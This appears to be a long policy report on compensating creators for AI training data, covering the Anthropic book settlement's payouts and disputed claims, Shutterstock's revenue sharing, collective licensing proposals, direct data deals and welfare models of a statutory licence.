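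A deadline like that is hardest on people who are difficult to reach. One author in Mexico learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline to withdraw. She spoke Spanish and couldn't understand the notice, and then she had a stroke. The judge let her withdraw late, but refused the same request from a Californian entertainment lawyer who had been sent three letters.

### Authors, publishers and the state of payment

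For ordinary trade and university press books, the author and the publisher each get half by default, unless their contract sets a different split. Educational books have no default, so each claim depends on the contract. Authors who own all the rights, such as self-published authors, keep the full payment. A novelist with a current publisher can expect about $1,560 in total, and two co-authors would get about $780 each. If every book were split in half, authors would receive about 46% of the $1.5 billion, but the real share should be higher because some authors own all their rights.

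Many authors resented publishers getting half, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The Authors Guild defends the default split, saying it reflects normal contracts and spares most claimants paperwork. The split also follows copyright law, which treats a publisher with an exclusive licence as the legal owner of the right to publish, and the author as its "beneficial" owner.

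The default caused problems for books whose licences had ended. In September 2026, when claimants first saw what others had claimed, authors found publishers claiming 50% or even 100% of the payment for books whose rights had returned to the author years earlier. Writer Beware received the same complaint about so many publishers that it suspected a fault in the claims system or its data. Several of the publishers told authors that the administrator was correcting the errors. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) explains that the time allowed for settling such disagreements was extended from 30 days to 60. A special master, a neutral lawyer appointed by the court, decides any remaining disputes, and nobody can appeal.

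An author who didn't check the notice might therefore lose half an award to a company with no right to it. The payment would still count towards the payout rate, just as a royalty sent to the wrong songwriter does.

Anthropic's settlement payments had only just begun at the end of November 2026. The company is paying in instalments, and $1.083 billion, including interest, was available for the first round. The lawyers set that payment at $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). The date then slipped by about a week, with the first payments expected in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reported that authors were receiving them.

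That round excludes books in dispute. Faisal said it covered nearly 450,000 books, but that is more than the total number claimed. Even if every claimed book had been undisputed, the first round would have come to $971 million, or 65% of the settlement. Anthropic floated on the stock market in mid-November and owes the remaining $450 million within 30 days of the flotation. Payments held up by simple errors should follow in December. If the rest goes as planned, the eventual payout rate will be close to 92%, higher than that of any long-running scheme with published figures.

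### Shutterstock's contributor fund

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, has paid for training without being taken to court first. It licenses its picture library to AI developers and shares part of the revenue with the photographers and illustrators who supplied the pictures. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, describes the formula, which pays by volume:

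payment to a contributor = contributors' pool × (the contributor's pictures ÷ all pictures in the licensed collection)

In an invented example, the pool for one licence is $5 million and the collection holds 500 million pictures. Each picture earns one cent, so a photographer with 3,000 pictures receives $30. Shutterstock signed several licences worth more than $10 million each in 2023 and 2024, but even sums that large come to very little per picture when they are divided among hundreds of millions of pictures.

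The scheme should be cheap to run. Unlike most training data, Shutterstock's pictures are already linked to their contributors' accounts, so the company doesn't have to search for contributors or match them to their work.

One weakness of paying by volume is that a careful portrait earns the same as a blurred photo of a car park. Chaimanowong points out that it also rewards contributors for uploading large numbers of AI-generated pictures, unless the platform can detect them. That would take money from other contributors and make the collection worse for training. The alternative is to pay according to how much each picture influenced the model. One method, Data Shapley, estimates a picture's value by measuring how much the model improves when developers add the picture to many different subsets of the data. This often requires retraining the model many times, so it is more practical for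 a few large suppliers than for millions of individuals.

Some creators may also lose ordinary sales when a platform shares revenue. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a platform like Shutterstock, with two creators, one better than the other, and customers who can either buy a creator's picture or have the platform's AI make one. The platform sets both prices. It needs both creators to stay because its AI is worse without their work, and a creator stays only if her income covers the cost of taking part.

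Without compensation, that means

platform's royalty rate × her sales ≥ her cost of taking part

If the royalty rate is 30% and taking part costs her $90 a year, she has to sell at least $300 of pictures or she will leave and take her work with her. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to make those sales. With compensation, the condition becomes

platform's royalty rate × (her sales + half of the AI's sales) ≥ her cost of taking part

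Once the AI sells $600 of pictures a year, the weaker creator stays on the platform even if she sells nothing herself. The platform can then raise the price of creators' pictures, and her customers move to the AI. In the model she loses all her sales and only supplies training data, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

Both creators still end up with more money than they would have had without compensation, while customers lose because they pay more. The result therefore isn't an argument against paying creators, but it suggests that payment for training can replace a creator's market instead of adding to it. That matters to anyone who wants the fund to keep photographers taking photographs. The finding depends on the platform needing its creators to stay. A novelist whose book is already in a general-purpose model has no such leverage over the developer, with or without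 a fund.

### Licences few people have chosen

Collecting societies have begun to offer AI licences to people who don't sell through one platform. Sweden's STIM launched its music licence in September 2025 with one named customer, a start-up called Songfox. A year earlier, Germany's GEMA had proposed that companies selling AI-generated music pay 30% of their net income. GEMA also brought the Munich case over ChatGPT and song lyrics, so its offer comes with a threat of litigation. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced in April 2025 that it was preparing a licence for training generative AI with the societies for authors and publishers. A tariff and a launch customer show what societies hope to charge, but overhead and payout rates can't be measured until developers have paid and the societies have distributed the money.

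Voluntary licences also need rightsholders to act, and few do. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes very large lists of links to captioned pictures on the web, which developers have used to train image generators. Shcherbakov and colleagues (2025) found that about 0.07% of the rightsholders in LAION's dataset had opted in to AI training and about 2% had opted out.

For a collection with 100,000 rightsholders, that would mean 70 who had agreed, 2,000 who had refused and 97,930 who had done neither. A developer could use the work of 70 people if the law required consent in advance, and of 98,000 if it allowed training unless someone objected. The number of works available for training therefore depends almost entirely on the legal default, and very little on what rightsholders want.

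The silence doesn't show agreement, since some photographers may never have heard of LAION. Among people who expressed a choice, refusals outnumbered consents by nearly 30 to one. That ratio isn't a reliable measure of opinion either, because people who object have a reason to act, while those who don't mind gain little by opting in unless they are paid.

The Anthropic settlement shows how much a letter and a substantial payment can raise participation. Rightsholders had to act to be paid, as they do under a voluntary licence, and they did so for 91% of the books. Refusals were rare, at 0.4% of the listed books, compared with 1.4% of the planned total in Norway's online library. Few people refuse whether they receive $3,000, a few euros or nothing, so a low refusal rate is little evidence of whether the terms are good.

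### Deals with large companies

Most of the known money paid for access to training data has come through direct deals between AI companies and large content owners. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly reported deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. News was the most common subject (26 deals), followed by images (16), academic work (15) and material posted by users (14). OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the deals.

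Only 16 of the deals had a published price. Fifteen of those had no provision for sharing revenue with creators, and together they were worth $677.3 million, less than half the Anthropic settlement. Another 57 prices are secret, so the true total could easily be larger than the settlement. News Corp's deal alone was worth about $250 million over five years.

Six of the 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of the six came with an amount, which was $2,500. Companies may pay their writers under private arrangements, so the public record probably understates what creators receive, but writers can't check arrangements they haven't seen. The deals that Jia and colleagues could examine were mostly flat fees, with no extra payment if the developer trained on the material again or earned more from it.

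Reddit is the clearest example of who gets the money. By early 2024 the discussion site had agreed data licences worth $203 million, while the volunteers who wrote its posts received nothing. Its terms let it reuse whatever they wrote. The buyers wanted users' comments, though many users would never have expected payment for them.

The prices in these deals are an imperfect guide to what developers would pay for training alone. Four of the 73 deals involved litigation, and a publisher that might sue can ask for a higher price.

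Direct deals leave out freelancers and anyone else without a large catalogue, and the Anthropic settlement reached only some of those left out. Several Italian publishers asked the court to add their books to the settlement, but it replied that books not on the settlement's list were not its concern. The publishers kept their right to sue in America at their own expense.

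## Would a training fund meet the same failures?

A fund that paid only for published books could probably avoid most of the problems of the older schemes. A fund that paid for everything in a language model's training data would probably do worse than any of them, because it would owe most of its money to people nobody can identify, in sums too small to be worth sending. Experts who disagree about whether collective licensing can work for AI are often thinking of different kinds of works.

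### Finding the owners

Developers could supply a list of what they copied, but somebody would still have to work out who owns each file and web page. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that ownership records for online material are incomplete and asked, in *Generative AI* (2025), whether developers would need permission from everyone who has posted something online.

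Software could do much of the searching that took archivists hours per work, and AI should make that searching cheaper. But these tools can't find the name of an anonymous poster or read a contract that exists only in a publisher's files.

Even when a book's author is known, it can be unclear who has the right to license it for AI training, because older publishing contracts don't mention it. In a talk transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), Samuelson asked whether that right therefore stayed with the author, and whether someone would have to read every contract to find out. The Anthropic settlement avoided most of that work by splitting each payment equally between author and publisher by default, but this led to some wrong claims from publishers.

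Most commercial books have an ISBN and a publisher to write to, so their owners are easier for a training fund to trace than the owners of old photographs were for Britain's orphan-works scheme. Owners of material on the open web are much harder to trace.

### Getting them to register

Registration would work much as it did in the older schemes. A fund that paid a few dollars a year would probably have a registration rate closer to the LAION picture dataset's 0.07% opt-in rate than to the 91% claim rate of the Anthropic settlement, where each book was worth about $3,000. Most people who write on the web have never joined a collecting society or expected to be paid.

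Collecting societies are only beginning to gather permission for AI training. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States has a training licence that rightsholders can join, according to its *AISTL Overview Sheet* (2026). The licence is voluntary and non-exclusive, so a publisher can join and still make its own deals. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the center's general business licences offer rights to millions of works, but their AI provisions cover use inside the subscribing companies.

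Matthew Sag, a legal scholar who thinks AI training is generally fair use, doubts in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that the center has permission from the right owners. Samuelson shares this doubt and adds that the center doesn't hold the data. A radio station that buys a music licence already has the records, but an AI developer often wants clean files as much as legal permission. That is one reason developers deal directly with publishers.

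### No record of use

The MLC knows which recordings people streamed, even when it can't find the owners of the songs. The law firm EIP's *Sustainable models* suggests that AI licensing could follow the streaming model of paying creators per stream. But a chatbot has no equivalent of a stream. When it answers a question about pruning roses, it draws on weights shaped by the whole training collection, and no log shows which gardening books helped. A training fund would therefore have a harder matching problem than the MLC, because it would lack a record of use as well as a record of owners.

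Chatbots that look up articles before answering are an exception, because the developer can record each page the system retrieves. A collecting society could then charge for each use. Sag accepts that the case for licences is stronger here, since the answers sometimes quote or closely paraphrase the article.

Data attribution methods are meant to estimate how much each work contributed to a model. The simplest method searches the training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. It can detect copying, but most answers don't repeat a single source, and a common sentence may appear on thousands of pages.

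A more ambitious method is to work out how the model would have behaved without training on a particular work. The direct way is to retrain it without that work. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of works, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically.

Even an exact answer can mislead. Suppose two news sites report the same event, and a model can answer a question about it if it trained on at least one of the reports. Removing either report changes nothing, so each looks worthless, although removing both would spoil the answer. Data Shapley, the method that tests many subsets of the data, deals with this by averaging over the orders in which a developer could add the reports. If report A goes in first, it raises the model's score from 0 to 1. If report B is already there, A adds nothing:

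A's credit = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

Each report gets half the credit, which seems fair. But the full calculation needs a score for every combination of works. Two reports have four combinations, counting the empty one, and 30 reports have more than a billion, so practical versions test only a sample.

The result also depends on what the score measures. Different works would get credit if the model were tested on legal questions rather than poetry, so someone still has to decide which abilities count towards payment. Sag wrote in November 2025 that there was no reliable way to tell which books, articles or images had most influenced a model's output. Attribution may help a developer decide which large collection to buy, but it is not yet a sound basis for paying millions of people.

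A fund could instead pay for each work in the training data, regardless of its influence. That would remove the need to measure influence, and matching would be fairly easy for books. A fund could also pay only people who register, as India's plan would. Its payout rate could then approach 100% even if most people whose work trained the models received nothing, so a high payout rate would be poor evidence that such a fund was fair.

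### Dividing the pool

Disputes over how to divide a training fund would probably be worse than the long arguments between film companies and sports leagues over American cable fees. Those groups had viewing figures to work from, whereas the fund would cover novels, songs, photographs, computer code and forum posts, with no common unit for comparing them and no record of use.

One possible shortcut is to pay in proportion to what a work earns elsewhere. The U.S. Copyright Office's February 2025 report on the economics of AI suggested revenue as a rough proxy for a work's relative value, according to Stephens in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. Revenue data would be easy to get for bestselling novels. But a free blog or a volunteer-written encyclopaedia earns nothing, and its text may be just as useful for training.

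The formula may also affect who keeps supplying work. In Luo and colleagues' model of a content platform, an equal split of AI revenue lets a creator stay on the platform even if her work barely improves the AI. Paying creators by how much their work improves the AI moves money towards the better creator, and the weaker one may leave if her work adds little. The model is too simple to predict how a national fund would work, but it shows that a more accurate formula can conflict with the aim of supporting as many creators as possible.

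Legislators would also have to decide whether a developer pays for a work once or every time it trains on the work. Stephens lists this among the objections Samuelson raised in an earlier paper. A charge on yearly revenue avoids the question, since the developer pays for as long as it sells the model.

### Who would gain most

Large rightsholders have done well from older schemes because they register their works properly and have seats on the boards. They would have the same advantages in a training fund and gain a new one, because a news group, for example, could sign a private deal and also collect from the fund, unless the rules prevented it.

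The Copyright Office's economics report considered a statutory licence that left out rightsholders who could earn more from their own deals. This would limit how much of the fund the biggest companies could take, but the remaining owners would be the hardest to find and the most expensive to pay. Including the large catalogues would lower average costs, but more of the money would go to the companies that needed it least.

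A compulsory licence could also benefit established developers, because those that trained their models before it took effect would have paid nothing, while newcomers would have to pay from the start. Samuelson said established firms would be happy to have "the ladder pulled up behind them". Charging for sales instead of training, as Open Future proposes, would largely fix this, because developers would have to pay for older models as well. Samuelson also noted that American publishers and authors think they would need an exemption from competition law to set prices together.

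### Withdrawn works and training abroad

When an author withdraws a book from Norway's online library, the library can take down the scan, but a developer would have to retrain a finished model to remove the book from it. In practice, then, an opt-out could apply only to the next model. A fair rule might require the developer to keep paying the author for as long as the old model stayed on sale, but that wouldn't satisfy an author who objected to the use itself.

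A licence limited to training would leave developers open to claims over passages the model repeats, while one that also covered its output might take too much control away from rightsholders. Device levies rarely face this problem, since private copies normally stay with the person who made them.

Training can also move abroad much more easily than most uses that societies license. A radio station needs a licence where its listeners are, but a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, and the Getty ruling suggests that British copyright would do little to stop this. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, aims for a "Brussels effect", according to *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration*, in which companies follow the EU's opt-out rule elsewhere in order to sell in Europe.

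Even with a charge on local sales, governments would need to pay each other's authors, and the precedent isn't encouraging. The EU has had rules for cross-border music licences since 2014, but official reviews in 2021 and 2025 found that nobody had made full use of them, according to Wolters Kluwer.

### The case that it can't be done

Samuelson's 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examines whether collective licensing is feasible for AI training. Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *At the boundary* as part of a special feature on law and AI. According to their summary, she considered statutory payments and levies on commercial products, and drew attention to prohibitive transaction costs. Large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but these costs make collective licensing unfeasible for individual authors without some intervention.

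She was blunter in her 2025 slides: "Transaction costs would likely swamp payouts". She also found a problem with each way the United States might get a collective licence. She considered Congress too dysfunctional to pass one. A court could order a licence after a successful lawsuit, but only for the parties in that case. Creating one through a class action was hard, as the Google Books settlement had shown. She added that the Copyright Office's later proposal for a licence covering digitised books had received overwhelmingly negative responses.

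Samuelson told the same audience that the copyright owners "have a point", because developers had built valuable systems from their work and generally paid nothing. But in RightsTech's *Copyright and AI* (2024), she argued that past collective licences covered uses that exploited a work's expression, and that training doesn't exploit it. That argument concerns whether developers owe anything, so someone could reject it and still agree with her about the cost.

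Sag compares ASCAP, which licenses music, with an imagined equivalent for language models. ASCAP can keep its costs low because it knows what gets played and can ignore most songs. It sends no direct deposit below $1 and no cheque below $100, so composers whose work is rarely performed get nothing. A body for language models would have no record of use, so it would have to divide its money equally among everyone with a possible claim, including people who wrote social media posts. Almost every share would be too small to pay out. Sag argues that the body would pay the large owners who already had deals and hardly anyone else, and would work more like a tax than a licence.

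He also thinks deals with publishers could never supply enough text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much. The existing deals may also not show much about the price of training rights, because some buyers are paying for reliable access to the material or for the right to show summaries of it. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue over them, so its buyers were mainly paying for access.

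Sag's argument about quantity is strong, but his claim that a fund would have no better option than an equal split goes too far. France divides levy money using surveys, and Kopinor pays Norwegian illustrators' organisations based on a sample. A training fund could similarly divide its money using data on book sales, library loans or readership. The payments would be imprecise, as levy payments are, but they could reach individual authors.

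### The case for a smaller task

Gervais and Finlay, writing before Samuelson, propose licensing much less than the whole internet. They would leave large catalogues to direct deals and use voluntary collective licences where direct deals are impractical. For example, a developer that trained on millions of books could buy one blanket licence from a society for authors and publishers. They admit that societies would need better databases, clearer authority from their members to license AI uses, and new ways to share out the money.

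Lawyers for the publishing industry similarly argue that developers need a manageable number of licences for professional works and can afford them. Samuelson reports that the Copyright Office and most copyright industry groups favour voluntary collective licensing. Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, notes that the terms of text licences are far from standard and argues for experimenting with private arrangements.

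Image generators provide the best evidence for this side. *Dream machine* (2026), a polemic in favour of training with consent, points to Getty's image generator, trained only on the company's own licensed library, and to Moonvalley's licensed video model, Marey. It also counts Adobe's Firefly among the commercially successful models built on consent, and says Firefly had produced 22 billion images and other items by April 2025. Sag doesn't accept that specialised models of this kind show anything about large language models, which need far more varied material.

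Rights holders and AI developers both have a legal reason to care whether licences are practical. In an American case over photocopied journal articles, a court held that a company's copying was not fair use, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center sold licences for it, according to Samuelson's slides. If training licences became easy to buy, fair use might become harder for developers to defend. But so far the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* have rejected the argument that authors are entitled to a market for training licences.

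The smaller task also has a gap, because copyright protects blog posts as well as novels. If courts decided that training needed permission, a licence for books wouldn't protect a developer from claims by bloggers. In the United States, the registration rule that limited the Anthropic settlement narrows this gap, since few bloggers register their work. In other countries, legislators would have to decide how to treat work outside the licence. They could let developers train on it without paying, which developers would probably welcome more than bloggers would.

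### What each work would earn

A simple formula shows how much depends on which works the fund covers:

payment per work = revenue × royalty rate × (1 − overhead) ÷ works claimed

Suppose one developer earns $50 billion a year and pays 5% of it into the fund, the bottom of the range that European Parliament members once suggested as an interim fee. The fund collects $2.5 billion. If it spends 10% on running costs, in line with Peukert's average for established European societies, it has $2.25 billion left to share equally. The table shows what happens if all of that goes to each group of works in turn.

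| Works covered | Works claimed | Payment per work per year |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial books | 440,490, the number claimed in the Anthropic settlement | About $5,100 |
| All professional works | 100 million (assumed) | $22.50 |
| Open web | 15 billion pages (assumed) | 15 cents |

The number of books comes from actual claims but is low for a permanent fund because the settlement covered only books with a timely American registration. If owners claimed four million books, each would bring in about $560. The figure of 100 million professional works is a cautious guess. The MLC's database alone lists more than 54 million songs, and the publishers suing OpenAI in New York claim rights in another 10.8 million works. The web figure is based on the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, at an assumed 1,000 tokens a page.

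Overhead affects the payment per book much less than the number of works does. Britain's Publishers' Licensing Services keeps a little over 5% of the money it handles, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*. At that rate, the payment per book would rise to about $5,400. Adding all the other professional works would cut it to less than $24.

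Paying by length would help novelists a little and newspapers hardly at all. The fund would pay $150 for each million tokens in a 15-trillion-token collection, so a 100,000-word novel would earn about $20. The *New York Times* publishes about 47 million tokens a year by Sag's figures, which would earn about $7,100. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth an average of $50 million a year, although it pays for more than training. No large publisher would give up a deal like that for a share based on length.

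Low registration would raise the payment for each web page. If owners claimed only 1% of the 15 billion pages and the fund divided all the money among those pages, each would earn $15. A blogger with 20 pages would get $300, and a company with a million pages would get $15 million. People who never registered would in effect be paying those who did. Payments of that size would also attract false claims, and checking who wrote each page would add to the running costs.

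If everyone claimed, the cost of distributing the money would become the main problem. ALCS spends about £50 (roughly $65) a year for each writer it pays. At that rate, distributing money to a million book authors would cost $65 million, less than 3% of what the fund collected. Distributing it to 100 million web users would cost $6.5 billion, more than twice the whole fund. Samuelson's warning about transaction costs therefore applies much more to the open web than to books. An automated system might cut the cost to $1 per person, which would leave about $24 a year for each of the 100 million, but it would first have to identify them and what they had written.

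## Is a statutory licence still worth having after its costs?

In the study for the European Parliament that produced the 10.1% overhead figure, Peukert also estimates that the benefits to society of a statutory licence for AI training would easily justify its costs. But that result depends less on overhead than on how much AI needs new human work, which nobody has measured well.

Payments under the licence are useful only if they keep people producing the new material AI needs to stay up to date. Paying for a book that already exists cannot increase the number of books, so Peukert sees no economic reason to pay for past works. India's and Open Future's plans would also pay for existing works, which in this model mostly moves money from users to rightsholders.

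### How the model works

The model starts with how much users value AI:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

A is the most that any user would pay. D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may train on. The exponent γ sets how much the missing works matter. μ is freshness, and m sets how strongly users' valuation depends on it. Freshness is the number of new works, N, divided by the number needed to replace those that go out of date, λD, capped at 1.

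Suppose there are 1,000 works and they lose 1.5% of their usefulness each month (λ). Fifteen new works a month keep the AI fully up to date. If only 12 appear, μ is 12/15, or 0.8, and with m at 0.5, A falls by 11%.

The next step is the price of AI:

p = A × (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κr)

Here r is the royalty, as a share of AI companies' sales, and κ measures competition. At κ = 1 competition is perfect, and at 0.5 the price is what a monopolist would charge. The quantity sold is Q = (A − p) ÷ B, where B sets how quickly customers drop out as the price rises. Total sales are S = p × Q. The royalty then pays into a pool:

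F = (1 − τ)rS

F is what reaches creators, and τ is overhead. Making N works costs φN^ψ, where φ is the cost of the first work and ψ determines whether the cost per work rises as people make more. The pool has to cover only ΔT, the cost of the works that people would not make without payment. The best royalty is the lowest one that covers ΔT.

Total welfare, W, adds up everyone's gains and subtracts the real costs:

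W = users' gains + AI companies' profits + royalties − ΔT − τrS

Users' gains are the difference between what AI is worth to them and what they pay. The royalty itself is a transfer, so it reduces welfare only if the higher price drives users away. The table shows the values Peukert chose.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 404 and 834 | An experiment that offered Americans money to give up AI |
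| γ | 2.88 | How unevenly works in the LAION picture dataset cover different subjects |
| λ | 1.5% a month | Estimates of how long AI models and scientific papers stay useful |
| m | 0.5 | Judgement |
| κ | 0.988 | Chosen so that American AI sales come to about $2.25 billion a year |
| τ | 10% | The survey of European collecting societies |
| φ and ψ | $1.64 and 1.001 | The estimated cost of producing a song in 2011, adjusted for inflation |
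| Fall in new works without payment | 21.4% | Uploads to the photo site Unsplash |

### What the licence buys

The table below compares a statutory licence with a licensing market in which rightsholders and AI companies have equal bargaining power. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Statutory licence | Licensing market |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gains | 96.7 | 54.9 |
| AI companies' profits | 2.3 | 1.3 |
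| Creators' income after the cost of new works | 0.003 | 32.2 |
| Overhead | 0.243 | 3.8 |
| Total welfare | 98.8 | 84.6 |

Free training with no opt-out is valued at $79.8 billion. Adding an opt-out lowers that to $73.9 billion because some works are withdrawn and nobody pays for new ones.

Creators receive about $2.2 billion under the statutory licence, but making the extra works costs them all but $3 million of that. Administration costs about 80 times what they have left. The payment is deliberately kept this low because, in the model, anything above the minimum raises prices for users without producing more work. The result gives little support to campaigners who want a training fund to raise creators' living standards.

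On Peukert's figures, the royalty he calls modest takes about half of AI companies' sales. Overhead is $243 million, or 10% of the royalty pool, so the pool is $2.43 billion, and the companies keep the other $2.3 billion. They pass almost all of the royalty on to users, which roughly doubles the price. Users still gain because the price remains a tiny fraction of what AI is worth to them. The royalty's share is high mainly because the sales figure is so low. The same pool would be about 5% of $50 billion in sales.

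The licensing market in the comparison is also unlike any real one. Its overhead implies that rightsholders take about 97% of AI companies' sales, or $38 billion a year. The direct deals with AI companies whose prices are public total about $677 million. The $84.6 billion figure is therefore of little use for judging the deals publishers are signing now.

The published totals also appear to subtract overhead twice, because the creators' income is already net of it. Without the second deduction, the totals are about $99.0 billion and $88.4 billion, which reduces the licence's advantage from $14.2 billion to $10.6 billion.

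### When the ranking would change

According to Peukert, the best royalty can fall to almost nothing if overhead is high or competition is weak, but the study gives no threshold for either. A rough calculation from its formulas and results suggests that overhead would have to reach nearly 90% before free training did better than the licence, or a little under 80% if a monopolist sold all the AI. At 10% overhead, the licence would therefore beat free training even under a monopoly.

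Most of the older schemes are far from that point. Britain's orphan-works licence was close to it, and a fund that tried to pay 100 million web users at ALCS's cost per writer would be too. Under the model, a licence that pays for books or music is therefore much easier to justify than one that tries to pay everybody who has written online.

Overhead matters little because users' gains are about 40 times the size of the pool. The value of new works matters far more. The benefits of AI rise with the square of A, but setting m at 0.5 cancels out the squaring, so a 21.4% fall in new works cuts the total benefit by 21.4%. The licence's whole advantage over free training comes from this relationship. If the same fall cut the benefit by only 2.5%, free training would do just as well.

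Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. News goes out of date within hours, but an AI model can learn grammar or chemistry from old books. The economic model also assumes that AI technology improves at the same rate whatever the royalty, so it leaves out the possibility that developers could make up for missing works with better methods. One such method could be training on synthetic data, which AI generates. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, doubt that synthetic data can replace human work, because it depends on the real data behind it and can't supply genuine novelty. They also argue that paywalls and exclusive deals are already narrowing the supply of new material. Peukert is one of the paper's four authors.

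The cost of new work, $1.64, is another weak input. It can't be right for a novel or a film, and it looks low even for a song. If the missing works cost about eight times as much to produce, free training would come out ahead. The pool also pays only for works that would not otherwise exist, which no real fund could identify. By the model's cost figures, a fund that paid the same for every new work would need about $10 billion to bring back the missing fifth.

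The estimate of AI's value to users comes from the United States, although the study advises European legislators. People in six European countries valued other digital services at an average of 64% of the American figure, ranging from 26% in Romania to 82% in Belgium. The sales figure is also doubtful, since the study elsewhere puts American AI revenue at $7 billion. Peukert published an interactive version so that others could change the inputs, and warns that the results illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

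### Does unpaid training reduce new work?

The evidence for the 21.4% fall comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature pictures that companies could use to train commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not. Unsplash chose the pictures from those that its editors had already picked out and software had tagged as nature. The order of the pictures within the dataset was almost unrelated to how popular they or their photographers were.

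Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month. In a later version of the study, the fall is roughly 20%. The welfare model uses a figure from the period after August 2022, when generative AI became widely available. Professionals and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. People with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as those with one, which suggests that the dataset caused at least part of the change.

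The study gives good evidence that people react when a company uses their work to train AI, but much weaker evidence that they make less. The photographers didn't change their activity on Instagram, so some may have kept taking pictures and stopped giving them to Unsplash. That is still a loss of data for a developer who relies on open websites, but the welfare model treats it as a loss of creative work and includes the cost to society of replacing it.

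The study also did not test payment. These photographers were already giving their pictures away, so they lost no fee. Some may have objected to AI on principle, and a small royalty might not win them back. In October 2022 Unsplash also launched a paid service whose licence bans AI training, which may have affected the two groups differently.

Peukert cites three other studies of picture and art platforms with similar results, two of which found falls of about 20%. But AI tools or AI-made pictures had arrived on those platforms, so creators also faced new competition, which paying for training data would not remove.

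Other evidence shows that creators can respond to money. Parts of Italy that gained copyright under Napoleon later produced more and better operas, and artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. But gaining copyright for the first time is a much larger change than receiving a small annual payment. If a fund paid $22.50 a work, as in the earlier example covering all professional works, few writers would start another book because of it.

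### When payment replaces sales

In Peukert's model, creators only supply data, but many real creators also sell their work through a company whose AI competes with them. In Luo and colleagues' model of a picture platform, sharing AI revenue raises the weaker creator's income but ends her sales, because the platform no longer has to protect those sales to keep her on the platform.

Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with one creator at each end. A customer's net benefit from buying a creator's picture is its quality minus its price and its distance from the customer's taste. The AI can match any taste exactly, so the platform charges the full value of an AI picture, which leaves the buyer no net benefit. A customer therefore buys from the weaker creator only if her picture offers a positive net benefit, so her share of customers equals her quality minus her price.

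The table uses invented numbers. The creators' qualities are 0.5 and 0.8, the AI's quality is 0.65, creators get 30% of revenue, and each creator loses 1% of her quality by taking part.

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weaker creator's share of customers | 3.6% | 0% |
| Better creator's share of customers | 34% | 7.5% |
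| AI's share of customers | 63% | 92.5% |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0 | 0.085 |
| Better creator's income after costs | 0.039 | 0.099 |

Without compensation, 0.46 is the highest price that keeps the weaker creator on the platform. Compensation benefits society because more customers get pictures that suit them, but the platform keeps that gain by charging customers the full value of those pictures. As AI improves, creators' sales keep shrinking if they are compensated but hold steady if they are not.

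The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data and on the platform's AI earning nothing without their work. If prompting takes a lot of effort, some customers go back to buying from creators.

These assumptions fit Shutterstock better than a national licence. Under a statutory licence, rightsholders can't withdraw existing works, so the weaker creator has mostly lost the threat that protects her sales even before anyone pays her, though she could still stop making new works. The finding is therefore a weaker argument against a statutory licence than against revenue sharing on a platform. But it shows that a fund could keep new work coming, as Peukert wants, while more creators work mainly to supply AI.

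### Paying only for proven losses

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) proposes an alternative that needs no fund. Developers could train on everything without permission. After the model's release, a creator who had lost more than a set threshold could claim her lost profits from the developer.

In his model, each work loses a share h of its value because the AI can produce something close enough to the original. If h is 30%, a creator who would have earned $100,000 earns $70,000. With a compensation threshold of 10%, the developer owes her the missing $30,000. If h is only 5%, she bears the $5,000 loss herself. A lower threshold protects more creators and improves welfare in the model, as long as the developer can afford the claims.

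The model also compares free training with a full right to refuse. Under its simplest assumptions, free training is better if

g > h² ÷ (2 × (1 − h))

where h is now the average leak and g measures how much the works reduce the cost of training. If the average leak is 20%, g has to exceed only 0.025, but at 50% it has to exceed 0.25. Free training therefore looks best when most works lose little, and compensation is meant for the exceptions.

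This would avoid the cost of tracing every owner and the arguments over dividing a pool. Most creators would receive nothing, but most would have lost little.

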